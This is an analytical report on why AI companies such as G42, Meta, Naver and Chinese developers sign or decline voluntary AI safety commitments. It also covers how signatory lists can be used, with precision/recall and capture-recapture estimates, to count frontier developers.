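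Three kinds of evidence bear on it:

- **Documented condition:** a licence, contract or rule requires the signature.
- **Company statement:** the company cites its signature when it deals with a regulator, investor or customer.
- **Timing:** the company signed shortly before or after it got what it wanted.

A documented requirement by a supplier, investor or customer that a company sign would be conclusive evidence that it signed to gain access. A company's own statement shows how it wants others to see its signature, but not whether the signature impressed them. Timing is the weakest evidence because large companies make deals all year, so some will fall close to any signature.

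### G42's need for American chips

G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group that signed in Seoul, is a good test because it depended heavily on outsiders. It wanted advanced American chips, and the US government decides who in the United Arab Emirates may have them. Officials feared that the technology would reach China. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) recounts that the New York Times reported on G42's ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies in November 2023. Weeks later G42 announced that it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides."

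| Date | Event | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2024 | Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42 | Binding agreement on security, export controls and responsible AI |
| 21 May 2024 | G42 signs the Seoul commitments | Publish a safety framework |
| September 2024 | US licenses chips for a site in the UAE that Microsoft runs | Limits on who may enter the site or train models there, according to unnamed sources |
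| 6 February 2025 | G42 publishes its safety framework | None |
| 19 November 2025 | US approves up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for G42 | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" |
| 10 July 2026 | US lets G42 receive advanced chips without a licence | Ends on 6 April 2027 unless G42 becomes a US company or gets new approval |

None of the published or reported conditions required G42 to sign the Seoul commitments.

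### The investment came before the signature

Microsoft (2024) announced its investment in G42 five weeks before G42 signed the Seoul commitments, so G42 can't have used its signature to win the money. The deal gave Microsoft a minority stake and a seat on G42's board for its president, Brad Smith. It also came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which is between the two companies despite its name. They drew it up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

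The agreement covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on who the customers are (Microsoft, 2025). G42 had therefore accepted binding terms on responsible AI before it made voluntary promises about AI safety in Seoul. If it already had to set up some of the same procedures, keeping the Seoul promises would have taken less extra work.

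Microsoft's investment in G42 may have led G42 to sign. Microsoft also signed in Seoul and, as an investor with a seat on G42's board, could have encouraged G42 to do the same. G42's signature would then be a result of its access to capital, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

### What American officials asked for

The signature could have helped with access to chips, since the first licence came about four months after Seoul. But the licence's conditions had little to do with the Seoul commitments, which concern how dangerous a model may become before its developer must hold it back. The conditions restricted who could use the chips. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported, from unnamed sources, that Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and anyone on a US trade blacklist. Nobody could use the site to train models for people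 from the embargoed countries either.

In June 2024, a month after the Seoul commitments, the White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called Microsoft's partnership with G42 a "positive development" because it displaced Huawei. In Lim's report of his remarks, Chhabra doesn't mention the commitments.

The November 2025 approval is harder to assess because its detailed conditions seem to be secret. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions security and reporting requirements but doesn't detail them, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended making them public. An unpublished condition could in principle mention the Seoul commitments.

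The Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, in the same announcement. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that each company could buy up to 35,000 chips. Humain isn't on the Seoul list, so signing wasn't a requirement unless the department held the two companies to different standards.

In July 2026 the US government went further and dropped the licence requirement for G42 and its cloud division, Core42. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites the UAE's military cooperation, its trade with the United States and its controls on sensitive exports as reasons for the change, but not a safety commitment.

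The change also required far more than a signature, because G42 and Core42 will lose their status in April 2027 unless they become US companies or get new approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that American export-control experts had never seen such a clause and didn't know how G42 could satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. G42 replied that it already had American shareholders and entities and would comply with all applicable requirements.

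A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts deals that involve only certain preapproved entities, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. G42 presumably still benefits, since the July rule had approved it by name.

### Who else got chips

The July rule also lets eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Six of the eight had signed in Seoul, which might suggest that signing helped.

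But Apple and Oracle got the same treatment without signing, and five of the 11 American signers are not among the eight. One of them, Anthropic, has signed all five commitments, though it may not have planned a data centre in the UAE. A simpler explanation for the overlap is size. A company rich enough to build data centres in the Gulf is also likely to be invited to an AI summit, so the two lists would share many names even if officials never looked at the signatures.

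Two other signers gained nothing obvious. The Technology Innovation Institute is in Abu Dhabi, like G42, and signed on the same day, but the rule doesn't name it. It may be covered anyway, because the rule approves Emirati government agencies as a group and the institute is a state research body. The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai is a clearer case. The Commerce Department put it on its trade blacklist in January 2025, eight months after it signed in Seoul, so any benefit from signing didn't outweigh American concerns about China.

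### How G42 has used its signature

G42 (2025) published its safety framework on 6 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the promise made in Seoul. The press release mentions the Seoul signature in its first bullet point. In it, G42 promises a governance board, yearly outside reviews and thresholds for biological threats, cyberattacks and autonomous decision-making. In a single sentence, G42 also promises to work with other signers and names Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as existing partners.

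G42's press release is the best evidence that the company treated its signature as a credential. G42 announced publicly that it had kept a promise many of its American suppliers would recognise. Microsoft had made the same promise, and Britain added Nvidia to the list of signers the following day. But G42 didn't claim that signing had helped it obtain chips or money, and a company that cared only about safety could have issued the same release.

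The day after the November 2025 approval, G42 (2025) said that its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of compliance rules which it said had approval under Commerce Department guidelines, would govern the new chips. The press release doesn't mention Seoul. If G42 had thought its Seoul signature mattered to the officials who control chips, this would have been a natural place to mention it.

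A voluntary promise can still impress those officials. In February 2026 G42 announced plans for a system to secure American chips in its data centres. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised it before a congressional committee. Helberg called it a possible model for other large companies "on a voluntary basis", with cryptographic tracking and checks on who uses the chips. He said it could assure American policymakers that nobody was gaining improper access.

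Helberg's praise rewarded a company for a voluntary promise about the risk that American officials cared about most. The Seoul commitments address other risks, so signing them is a weak argument for a chip licence, though it might be a stronger one to a customer who worries about unsafe models.

### Binding promises as the better explanation

The whole sequence fits a simpler explanation, in which G42 got its chips through binding security undertakings and the Seoul signature was a by-product. Microsoft's own explanation of its export licences supports this. It wrote that it obtained its first licences for the UAE "in no small measure" because of its work to meet their cybersecurity, national security and other conditions. Those licences allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country. In September 2025 it obtained licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more,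 under what it called "updated and stringent" safeguards.

This statement comes from Microsoft, which has an interest in looking careful, and it concerns Microsoft's own licences rather than G42's. But it matches the conditions Axios reported and the Commerce Department's description of the approval G42 later received. An official who can hold a company to binding rules on access to a data centre learns little from its signature on a voluntary text. In the formula, q₁ and q₀ are then almost equal, so the credential is worth almost nothing.

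Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* attributes the UAE's wider access to AI chips in July 2026 largely to its part in the war, including dozens of airstrikes, and to years of lobbying. It also reports that Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national-security adviser who controls G42, had joined in a $500 million investment in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Democrats call that a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. If the war or the lobbying was decisive, G42's security promises and its signature contributed little to the wider access.

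The signature may still have been part of a wider effort to persuade American officials that G42 was a trustworthy partner. Within a few months, G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers, accepted binding terms from an American investor and signed an international safety commitment. It may have hoped that each step would help a little, even if the first two mattered far more. This is an inference from the timing, but it would explain why G42 signed a commitment that no licence required.

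This motive also matters for counting frontier developers. G42 needed foreign chips and foreign trust however capable its own models were, so it could have signed to get them even if it was not a frontier developer.

### Customers of Naver, IBM and Samsung

The South Korean companies Naver and Samsung had less reason to sign for access to chips. Hindustan Times describes the July change as giving the UAE the treatment that South Korea already had. Naver, Samsung and IBM more plausibly signed to win customers.

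Naver sells technology to foreign governments. Officials who buy an AI system from abroad have to worry about voters and parliament as well as price, and they can defend the purchase more easily if the supplier has made the same safety promises as Google and OpenAI. The signature would be most useful to Naver in countries where few people know the company. But it can't explain earlier sales, such as the contract to build digital copies of Saudi cities that Naver won in October 2023, seven months before the Seoul commitments.

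A tender could make the advantage explicit. Suppose a ministry awards up to 95 points for price and quality and five for having signed an international safety commitment. If Naver gets 78 of the 95 points and a competitor that hasn't signed gets 80, Naver's five points for signing would give it the contract by 83 to 80. Researchers could then cite the tender as written evidence that signing counted toward the award. CeRAI's proposal for India would go further, because a company that hadn't adopted a voluntary framework might be unable to win the contract.

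IBM sells to businesses, whose lawyers and security staff often question suppliers before buying. Signing a voluntary safety commitment gives IBM an easy answer when they ask about AI safety. Contract terms probably matter more to these customers, just as binding undertakings mattered more to American officials. Since 2023, IBM has offered to protect customers against copyright claims over its Granite models, a promise they can enforce in court.

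Samsung has the weakest reason of the three to sign. Companies that buy its memory chips care about speed, price and supply, and a promise about dangerous AI models affects none of those. People who buy its phones might care about the safety of the AI on them, but few will have heard of the Seoul commitments.

A published framework is probably more useful to a careful customer than a name on a list, because the customer can read what the company has promised to do. METR (2025) notes that IBM and Samsung published documents in response to the Seoul commitments, and it links to Naver's framework. Sales staff at all three companies therefore have a document to show customers, but this doesn't establish that any customer has asked for one. This motive is inferred from what the companies sell, which is even weaker evidence than timing.

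### Business deals around the New Delhi summit

The leading American laboratories had commercial reasons to please the Indian government when they signed the New Delhi commitments in February 2026. Around the time of the summit, OpenAI announced a deal with Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest IT companies, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru. Refusing a minister's request at his own summit could have strained their relations with a government that can help or hinder foreign companies through its data rules, its purchases and its decisions about data centres.

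The promise to improve testing across languages also added little work for a company that wanted Indian customers. OpenAI and Anthropic need models that work well in Hindi or Tamil to sell to people who speak those languages.

But companies save announcements for summits because ministers and reporters will be there, so a deal and a signature can fall in the same week even if they are unrelated. Tata Consultancy Services, a private-sector company, also had its own reasons to work with OpenAI whether or not OpenAI signed anything.

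Business interest may instead have affected who was asked to sign. A developer with plans for India is more likely to send its chief executive to New Delhi, and a host can most easily ask the people who attend. Companies with Indian deals would then appear on the list more often even if the deals had no effect on their willingness to sign. Without a record of whom the Indian government asked, nobody can tell the two explanations apart.

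## Why capable developers do not sign

A developer can be missing from a list of signers for at least five reasons, and the list looks the same in every case:

- The host never asked the developer to sign.
- The host asked, and the developer refused.
- The developer signed a different commitment instead.
- The developer started up, or caught up with the leaders, after the host had gathered the signatures.
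- Nobody outside the company and the host knows the reason.

Several reasons can apply at once. For example, a company might refuse a foreign government's text because it has just signed one at home.

A company's absence makes a list of signers a less accurate count of frontier developers only if that company is at the frontier. A capable non-signer is a developer that passes a stated test of being at the frontier but isn't on a given list.

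### How strong are the missing developers?

In September 2026, three Chinese models had similar scores on the Artificial Analysis index, according to press reports. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, had about 46 points, Zhipu.ai's GLM-5.3 had 45, and Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot, had 44. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Of the three Chinese developers, only Zhipu.ai had signed in Seoul.

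Artificial Analysis changed the tasks in October, so those scores are out of date. GLM-5.3 now scores 32, although the model has not changed, while Claude Opus 5.5 happens to score 58 again. The table also includes Arena's ranking for front-end development, which covers web design and coding, as published by IT之家 for the last full week of November.

| Developer | Index version 5, October | Arena front-end ranking, November | Signed in Seoul? |
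|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 1st | Yes |
| Moonshot | 46 | 17th | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 22nd | No |
| Zhipu.ai | 32 | No data | Yes |
| Alibaba | No data | 9th | No |
| Xiaomi | No data | 30th, with a smaller model | No |

Xiaomi has released the weights of MiMo-V2.6-Pro for anyone to download. No model with released weights scored above 32 on the new index, so if Artificial Analysis tested Xiaomi's model, it scored 32 or lower.

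Moonshot's score of 46 is for a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 12 points behind the leader. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind. That model was probably also Kimi K3.1 Pro. If so, a rule that counts developers within five points of the leader as frontier developers would have included Moonshot on the old version but not on the new one.

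The gap may have widened because 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers are less likely to have accidentally trained on. The new tasks may also suit Moonshot's models less well. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but it beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%.

Alibaba launched its Qwen4-Max model on 16 November, too late for the October figures. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports the company's claim that the model outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests. Arena votes give the claim some support, placing Qwen4-Max within the margin of error of GPT-6 Astra for front-end work. Alibaba also passes the test of intention, because its primary goal is artificial general intelligence and it plans 20 gigawatts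 of data centres by 2032.

Whether the Seoul list omits a frontier developer therefore depends on the test for "frontier". On the October index, a ten-point margin includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all signed, and none of the developers in the table that didn't sign. A fifteen-point margin adds Moonshot, and the test of intention adds Alibaba. DeepSeek and Zhipu.ai have the same score, so their present capability can't explain why only Zhipu.ai signed.

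### Meta and the EU Code

Meta's refusal of the EU Code is the clearest documented case of a company declining to sign when it had the chance. Meta is also a capable developer by at least one measure, since its Muse Wonder model ranked fourth overall on Arena in late November 2026.

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the European Commission published the Code, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign it. He said the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties" for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He also argued that it would slow AI progress in Europe and harm European companies (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). Meta had already complained that the Commission's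 work on general-purpose AI stifled innovation (Kroet, 2025).

The Commission, by contrast, holds that the Code adds no duties to the Act and gives signers more legal certainty. Both sides can be partly right, because the Code is more specific than the law. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code sets deadlines, which Zhang and colleagues describe as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code also expects a company to define risk tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached.

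A company that had planned to comply more cheaply would therefore have to do more than it thinks the law requires, and might worry about how the AI Office will interpret each measure. In his quoted remarks, Kaplan doesn't identify the measures he objected to, so outsiders can't check whether those measures go beyond the Act.

Other large developers viewed the same text more favorably. The Decoder reports that OpenAI considered the Code a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign but still needed to read the documents. In the interview, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted, he said the company wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Microsoft seems to have cared about its relationship with the regulator at least as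 much as the details of the Code.

Dislike of the law doesn't explain who refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Mistral signed even though it had joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act for two years. xAI objected to the copyright rules and signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which refused, could have done the same if copyright had been its only objection.

Meta signed four of the five commitments, including the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, but not the EU Code. Unlike the other four, the EU Code has a regulator that checks whether signers follow it and can fine companies. This record suggests that Meta accepts safety promises more readily when it controls what they require.

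That explanation has a weakness, because Meta later signed the EU's labelling code, which also supports a binding law. Another possibility is that the Code was harder for Meta to follow because it releases open-weight models, which a company can't monitor or withdraw once other people have copied them. But Mistral also releases open-weight models and signed the Code, so this can only be part of the answer. Meta's refusal is well documented, but its stated reasons may be incomplete.

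### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese pledge

The hosts of the Seoul summit tried to recruit Chinese companies. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the creators of the commitments approached several beforehand, but he doesn't name them. Only Zhipu.ai signed at the summit, so at least one other Chinese company must have been asked and either declined or not answered.

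That company was more likely Alibaba than DeepSeek, which Singer describes as little known before its breakthrough in January 2025. DeepSeek may have been absent in May 2024 only because the British and South Korean hosts did not think of it.

This can't explain why DeepSeek stayed off the list afterwards. Britain added two other Chinese developers in February 2025, when DeepSeek was in the news around the world. Britain's technology ministry didn't respond when MLex asked about the additions, so it isn't clear whether the new signers volunteered or whether Britain also approached DeepSeek.

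By then DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed a Chinese alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which an industry alliance organised with state backing. Seventeen companies signed in December 2024. Like the Seoul signers, they promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to be open about what the models can do and to build up their internal safety work. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025.

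The Chinese text is only a partial substitute for the Seoul text. According to Singer, it has more detailed requirements on data security and a specific promise about open-source models. The Seoul text focuses on setting limits for severe risks and deciding what to do when a model crosses one. A company could accept the Chinese text and still object to the most demanding part of the Seoul text.

The Chinese pledge came seven months after the Seoul summit, so it can't explain why Alibaba didn't sign in May 2024, though it may have made a later signature seem unnecessary. A company can also sign both texts. Singer counts 16 of the 17 companies as new to such promises, so one had already signed in Seoul, and it must have been Zhipu.ai.

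Chinese companies had good reasons to put the domestic pledge first. Zhang and colleagues explain that since August 2023 China has required providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Singer adds that earlier recommendations from the same industry alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs the domestic pledge may please its own regulator and gain some influence over the next law, benefits that Britain and South Korea could not offer.

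Chinese developers also had reason to doubt that signing would bring rewards abroad. The US government put Zhipu.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025, even though the company had signed in Seoul. But MiniMax and 01.AI signed the commitments weeks later, so the blacklisting didn't deter every Chinese developer.

There is less evidence about Moonshot and Xiaomi. In January 2025, Moonshot released a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1, and Xiaomi released its first MiMo model a few months later, so both became more obvious candidates after the original list was complete. Zhang and colleagues name neither company as a signer of the Chinese pledge, but they name only four of the 17 signers. The reasons for the two companies' absence are unknown.

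### Apple and Thinking Machines Lab

Apple is a prominent company missing from four of the five lists, but it may not be an example of a capable developer that did not sign. None of its models is in Arena's overall top ten or in the top six on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. If capability is the test, a list of frontier developers should leave Apple out.

Apple has had at least two chances to sign voluntary commitments. It joined the White House commitments in 2024, but it isn't on the European Commission's list of signers of the EU Code, which was open to any provider. It may be missing from the Seoul list because it refused to sign or because the hosts weren't interested in having it. Hindustan Times named no one from Apple among the guests at the White House lunch in September 2026.

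Lists of signers can miss developers founded after the lists were drawn up. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, launched in February 2025, so neither the White House in 2023 nor the hosts in Seoul could have asked it to sign. By November 2026 its Inkling 2 Small model was 28th in Arena's front-end ranking, ahead of Xiaomi's. That rank is below the frontier, and PYMNTS describes the company's latest release as a lower-cost model. But if a later model reached the frontier, the company would still be missing from the Seoul list until Britain or South Korea decided to add it.

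Thinking Machines Lab could sign the EU Code once it had a general-purpose model to offer, but it isn't among those signers either. It may have decided not to sign, or had too little business in Europe to consider it.

### The motives in reverse

The motives that lead some companies to sign can also explain why others don't. Suppose a company adds up everything it would gain and signs if

B + R + (q₁ − q₀) × A > p × c

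B is the reputation benefit and R is what signing saves the company in its dealings with regulators. The third term is the value of better access to chips, investment or customers. As before, p is the probability that the promise will apply and c is what the promise would cost if it did. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, with c fixed at 100.

| Case | Reputation | Regulation | Access | p | Expected cost | Signs? |
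|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.2 | 20 | Yes |
| No law in force or expected | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.2 | 20 | No |
| No business in the host's market | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 20 | No |
| Promise will probably apply soon | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.9 | 90 | No |

The company's models are no worse in any of the cases where it refuses to sign. In the last case they are probably better, because a promise about frontier models takes effect sooner for a company that is about to build one.

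A Chinese developer with mostly Chinese customers may have ignored the Seoul commitments because it lacked business in the host's market. That doesn't explain why Meta refused to sign the Code in Europe, where it has hundreds of millions of users and the law applies to it whether or not it signs. Meta fits the last case better, because the Code's measures would have applied to its models immediately, but Google and OpenAI signed despite being in much the same position.

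### Are non-signers careless?

The number of companies the host asked to sign a safety commitment affects how strongly a company's absence suggests that it cares less about safety.

Suppose half of all capable developers are careful. A careful developer accepts an invitation 80% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. If the host asks everyone, 20% of the careful developers and 60% of the careless ones are missing from the list. If it asks only a quarter of each group, 80% of the careful developers and 90% of the careless ones are missing. The share of missing developers that are careless is then:

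Host asks everyone: 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

Host asks a quarter: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

Without the list, a reader would have put the chance that a developer is careless at 50%. Absence from the list is therefore fairly strong evidence of carelessness if every developer could sign, but almost no evidence if the host asked few companies. On these assumptions, absence from the EU Code, which any provider can sign, is stronger evidence of carelessness than absence from the Seoul list.

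A non-signer may have done much of what a commitment asks. Meta refused the EU Code but has published a safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's review of the Seoul signers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that never signed the Seoul commitments, published a framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's further development or release. But the framework is meant as an example for other developers, so publishing it is weaker evidence of the laboratory's own conduct than a promise to follow it would be.

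Signing doesn't guarantee that a company will publish a framework either, since at least four of the original Seoul signers had still not done so nine months after the deadline.

Some safety work by non-signers is hard to see from outside. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or help with cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results. Alibaba added stronger security measures to Qwen4-Max after a series of incidents raised concerns about open-weight models, and The Straits Times reports that Tencent and Moonshot took similar steps. These examples don't show how well the measures work, but none of the four companies had signed in Seoul when it acted.

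## Using a signatory list to count frontier developers

The Seoul list includes IBM and omits Alibaba. A list with such errors can still support a count if someone measures its precision, the share of its names that are frontier developers, and its recall, the share of all frontier developers that it includes.

Suppose a list has 20 names, ten of which are frontier developers, and omits five other frontier developers. Its precision is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, and its recall is 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%.

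If n is the length of the list and N is the true number of frontier developers, the number of frontier developers on the list is n × precision. It is also N × recall. Setting the two equal gives

N = n × precision ÷ recall

For the list above, 20 × 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 15.

A list is the right length only when its precision and recall are equal, which happens when it has as many wrong names as missing ones. In the earlier restaurant example, both are 60% once the association's list reaches the correct length. When precision is lower than recall, the list is too long.

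The formula describes a list's errors, but it doesn't save any work over counting frontier developers directly. A researcher can find the precision just by checking the names on the list, but finding the recall requires tracking down every frontier developer that isn't on it. Without that search, the list gives only a minimum, n × precision, because recall can't exceed 100%. In the example, the minimum is ten.

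### Checking the 20 Seoul signers

Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that puts scores from many tests on a single scale, and 13 of the 20 Seoul signers have at least one model in the index. In the 1 September 2026 data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 14-point gap is about a year's progress.

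The strict test below counts a developer if its best model is within 7 points of the leader, which means at most about six months behind. The loose test allows 14 points, or about a year. Both margins are arbitrary but easy to understand.

| Seoul signer | Best model in the data | Points behind | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
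| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4 | Yes? | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 6.3 | Yes? | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 7.3 | No? | Yes |
| Zhipu.ai | GLM-5.2 | 10.5 | No | Yes |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 14.7 | No | No? |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 19.4 | No | No |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 20.0 | No | No |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 (2024) | 31.4 | No? | No? |
| Amazon | Nova Pro (2024) | 38.6 | No? | No? |
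| 01.AI | Yi-34B (2023) | 45.4 | No? | No? |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon 180B (2023) | 50.8 | No? | No? |
| IBM | None | No data | No | No |
| Naver | None | No data | No | No |
| Cohere | None | No data | No? | No? |
| G42 | None | No data | No? | No? |
| Inflection AI | None | No data | No? | No? |
| Magic | None | No data | No? | No? |
| Samsung Electronics | None | No data | No? | No? |

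A question mark means the answer is doubtful. Either Epoch AI's 90% range for a recent model's score includes the pass mark, or the data contain no model from that company newer than 2024, or none at all. IBM and Naver have no question mark because their models did poorly on Artificial Analysis's index.

Four developers that didn't sign in Seoul pass at least one of the tests:

| Missing developer | Best model in the data | Points behind | Strict test | Loose test |
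|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | Yes? | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.1 | Yes? | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 7.3 | No? | Yes |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling-Small | 12.3 | No | Yes? |

Four signers and two non-signers pass the strict test, which makes six frontier developers. Six signers and four non-signers pass the loose test, which makes ten. The next table adds three more margins and the compute test. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified models from 12 developers that passed the compute test. Nine are on the Seoul list, and the other three are ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco.

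| Test | Passing signers | Missing | Precision | Recall | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points | 2 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 2 |
| Within 7 points (strict) | 4 | 2 | 20% | 67% | 6 |
| Within 10 points | 5 | 3 | 25% | 63% | 8 |
| Within 14 points (loose) | 6 | 4 | 30% | 60% | 10 |
| Within 20 points | 9 | 4 | 45% | 69% | 13 |
| At least 10²⁵ operations, mid-2025 | 9 | 3 | 45% | 75% | 12 |

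The number of frontier developers ranges from 2 to 13 depending on the test, while the Seoul list has 20 names. The list is too long on all these tests, which is why precision is lower than recall in every row. It also omits some developers on every test except the narrowest.

The count also depends on the doubtful cases. Under the strict test, only Anthropic and OpenAI clearly pass, but the count would be eight if all six doubtful developers with recent scores also passed. Under the loose test, the list would have the right length only if all ten doubtful signers and the four missing developers passed. Even then, four names on the list would be wrong, and it seems very unlikely that Inflection, 01.AI and Samsung are all within a year of the leader.

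A second index, from Artificial Analysis, ranks some of the borderline companies differently. In September 2026 it placed Meta third among developers, ahead of xAI, Moonshot, Zhipu.ai and Google, whereas Meta is eighth in Epoch AI's data. One reason is that Epoch AI's data don't include Meta's newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, which Artificial Analysis gave 48 points when the leaders had 53. With up-to-date data, Meta would probably pass the strict test, which would raise the number of companies that pass to seven.

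The number of missing developers also depends on how thorough the search for them was. Epoch AI's data contain no models from ByteDance or Xiaomi. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored slightly higher than Zhipu.ai's best model on Artificial Analysis's index later in September. If Xiaomi passes the loose test, the true number of frontier developers is 11 and the list's recall falls to 55%.

Defining frontier developers by rank instead of by margin wouldn't solve the problem. If they are the top seven companies on an index, there are seven of them by definition, however far the seventh is behind the first.

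### Estimating the missing names from two lists

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of animals in a population they can't see all at once. Suppose they net 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. A week later they net 60 fish, and 15 have marks. Since a quarter of the second catch has marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish, and the lake holds about 400.

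The same reasoning works for two lists of companies. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ names, and m names are on both, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

A small overlap between lists suggests that each contains only a small part of the population. Comparing lists seems well suited to counting frontier developers, because it gives an estimate of how many are missing from the lists without anyone having to find them.

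Pairing the Seoul list with each of the other four gives these results. The New Delhi figure uses the 11 signers that The Asia Group names, and the EU figure includes xAI.

| Second list | Its length | Names also on the Seoul list | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House 2023 | 16 | 10 | 32 |
| New Delhi | 11 | 7 | 31 |
| EU Code | 22 | 9 | 49 |
| 2026 Accord | 6 | 6 | 20 |

The five lists form ten pairs, which give estimates from 17 (New Delhi and the Accord) to 50 (White House 2023 and the EU Code). Leaving out just one company, xAI, raises the estimate for Seoul and the EU Code from 49 to about 53.

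It isn't clear what these estimates measure. They can't be counts of the organisations that might sign such commitments, because the five lists already name 43, more than most of the estimates. They also can't be counts of the developers that pass the loose test, which number about ten.

### Where the method goes wrong

Voluntary AI commitments break four assumptions of capture-recapture: that both lists come from the same population, that being on one list doesn't affect a company's chance of being on the other, that every company has the same chance of being on a given list, and that neither list has ineligible names.

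Suppose there are really 40 frontier developers. Ten of the 40 are the "famous" companies in the table, and each host lists 90% of them and 10% of the rest. In the row on local companies, each host has 20 local developers and lists 60% of them and 20% of the others. The overlaps are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

| Case | First list | Second list | Overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
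| All assumptions hold | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Second host works from the first list | 20 | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| Companies sign one text instead of the other | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| Both hosts favour famous companies | 12 | 12 | 8.4 | 17 |
| Each host favours local companies | 16 | 16 | 4.8 | 53 |
| Ten different ineligible names on each list | 30 | 30 | 10 | 90 |

**Independent lists.** The Seoul hosts had an earlier list to work from. The UK government described the commitments as "building on Bletchley agreements with expanded list of signatories". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight of the 16 original signers had agreed around the Bletchley summit of November 2023 to give deeper access to their models before release. Inviting companies from an earlier list increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The Accord is the extreme case, because all six of its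 signers had already signed in Seoul. When every name on one list also appears on a longer one, the estimate always equals the length of the longer list.

Companies can also choose one text over another, which has the opposite effect. When 17 Chinese companies signed their domestic pledge in December 2024, the Seoul list had 16 signers, and only Zhipu.ai was on both. The formula gives 16 × 17 ÷ 1, or 272 developers.

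The method assumes that every developer has an equal chance of getting on a list, but obscure developers find it harder. OpenAI and Google are obvious companies for any host to invite, and their reputations gain from every list they join. The overlap between two lists therefore consists largely of prominent companies, which makes the estimate too low. Hosts that favour companies from their own country push the estimate up. The four Indian signers in New Delhi, for example, lengthen that list without adding to its overlap with any other.

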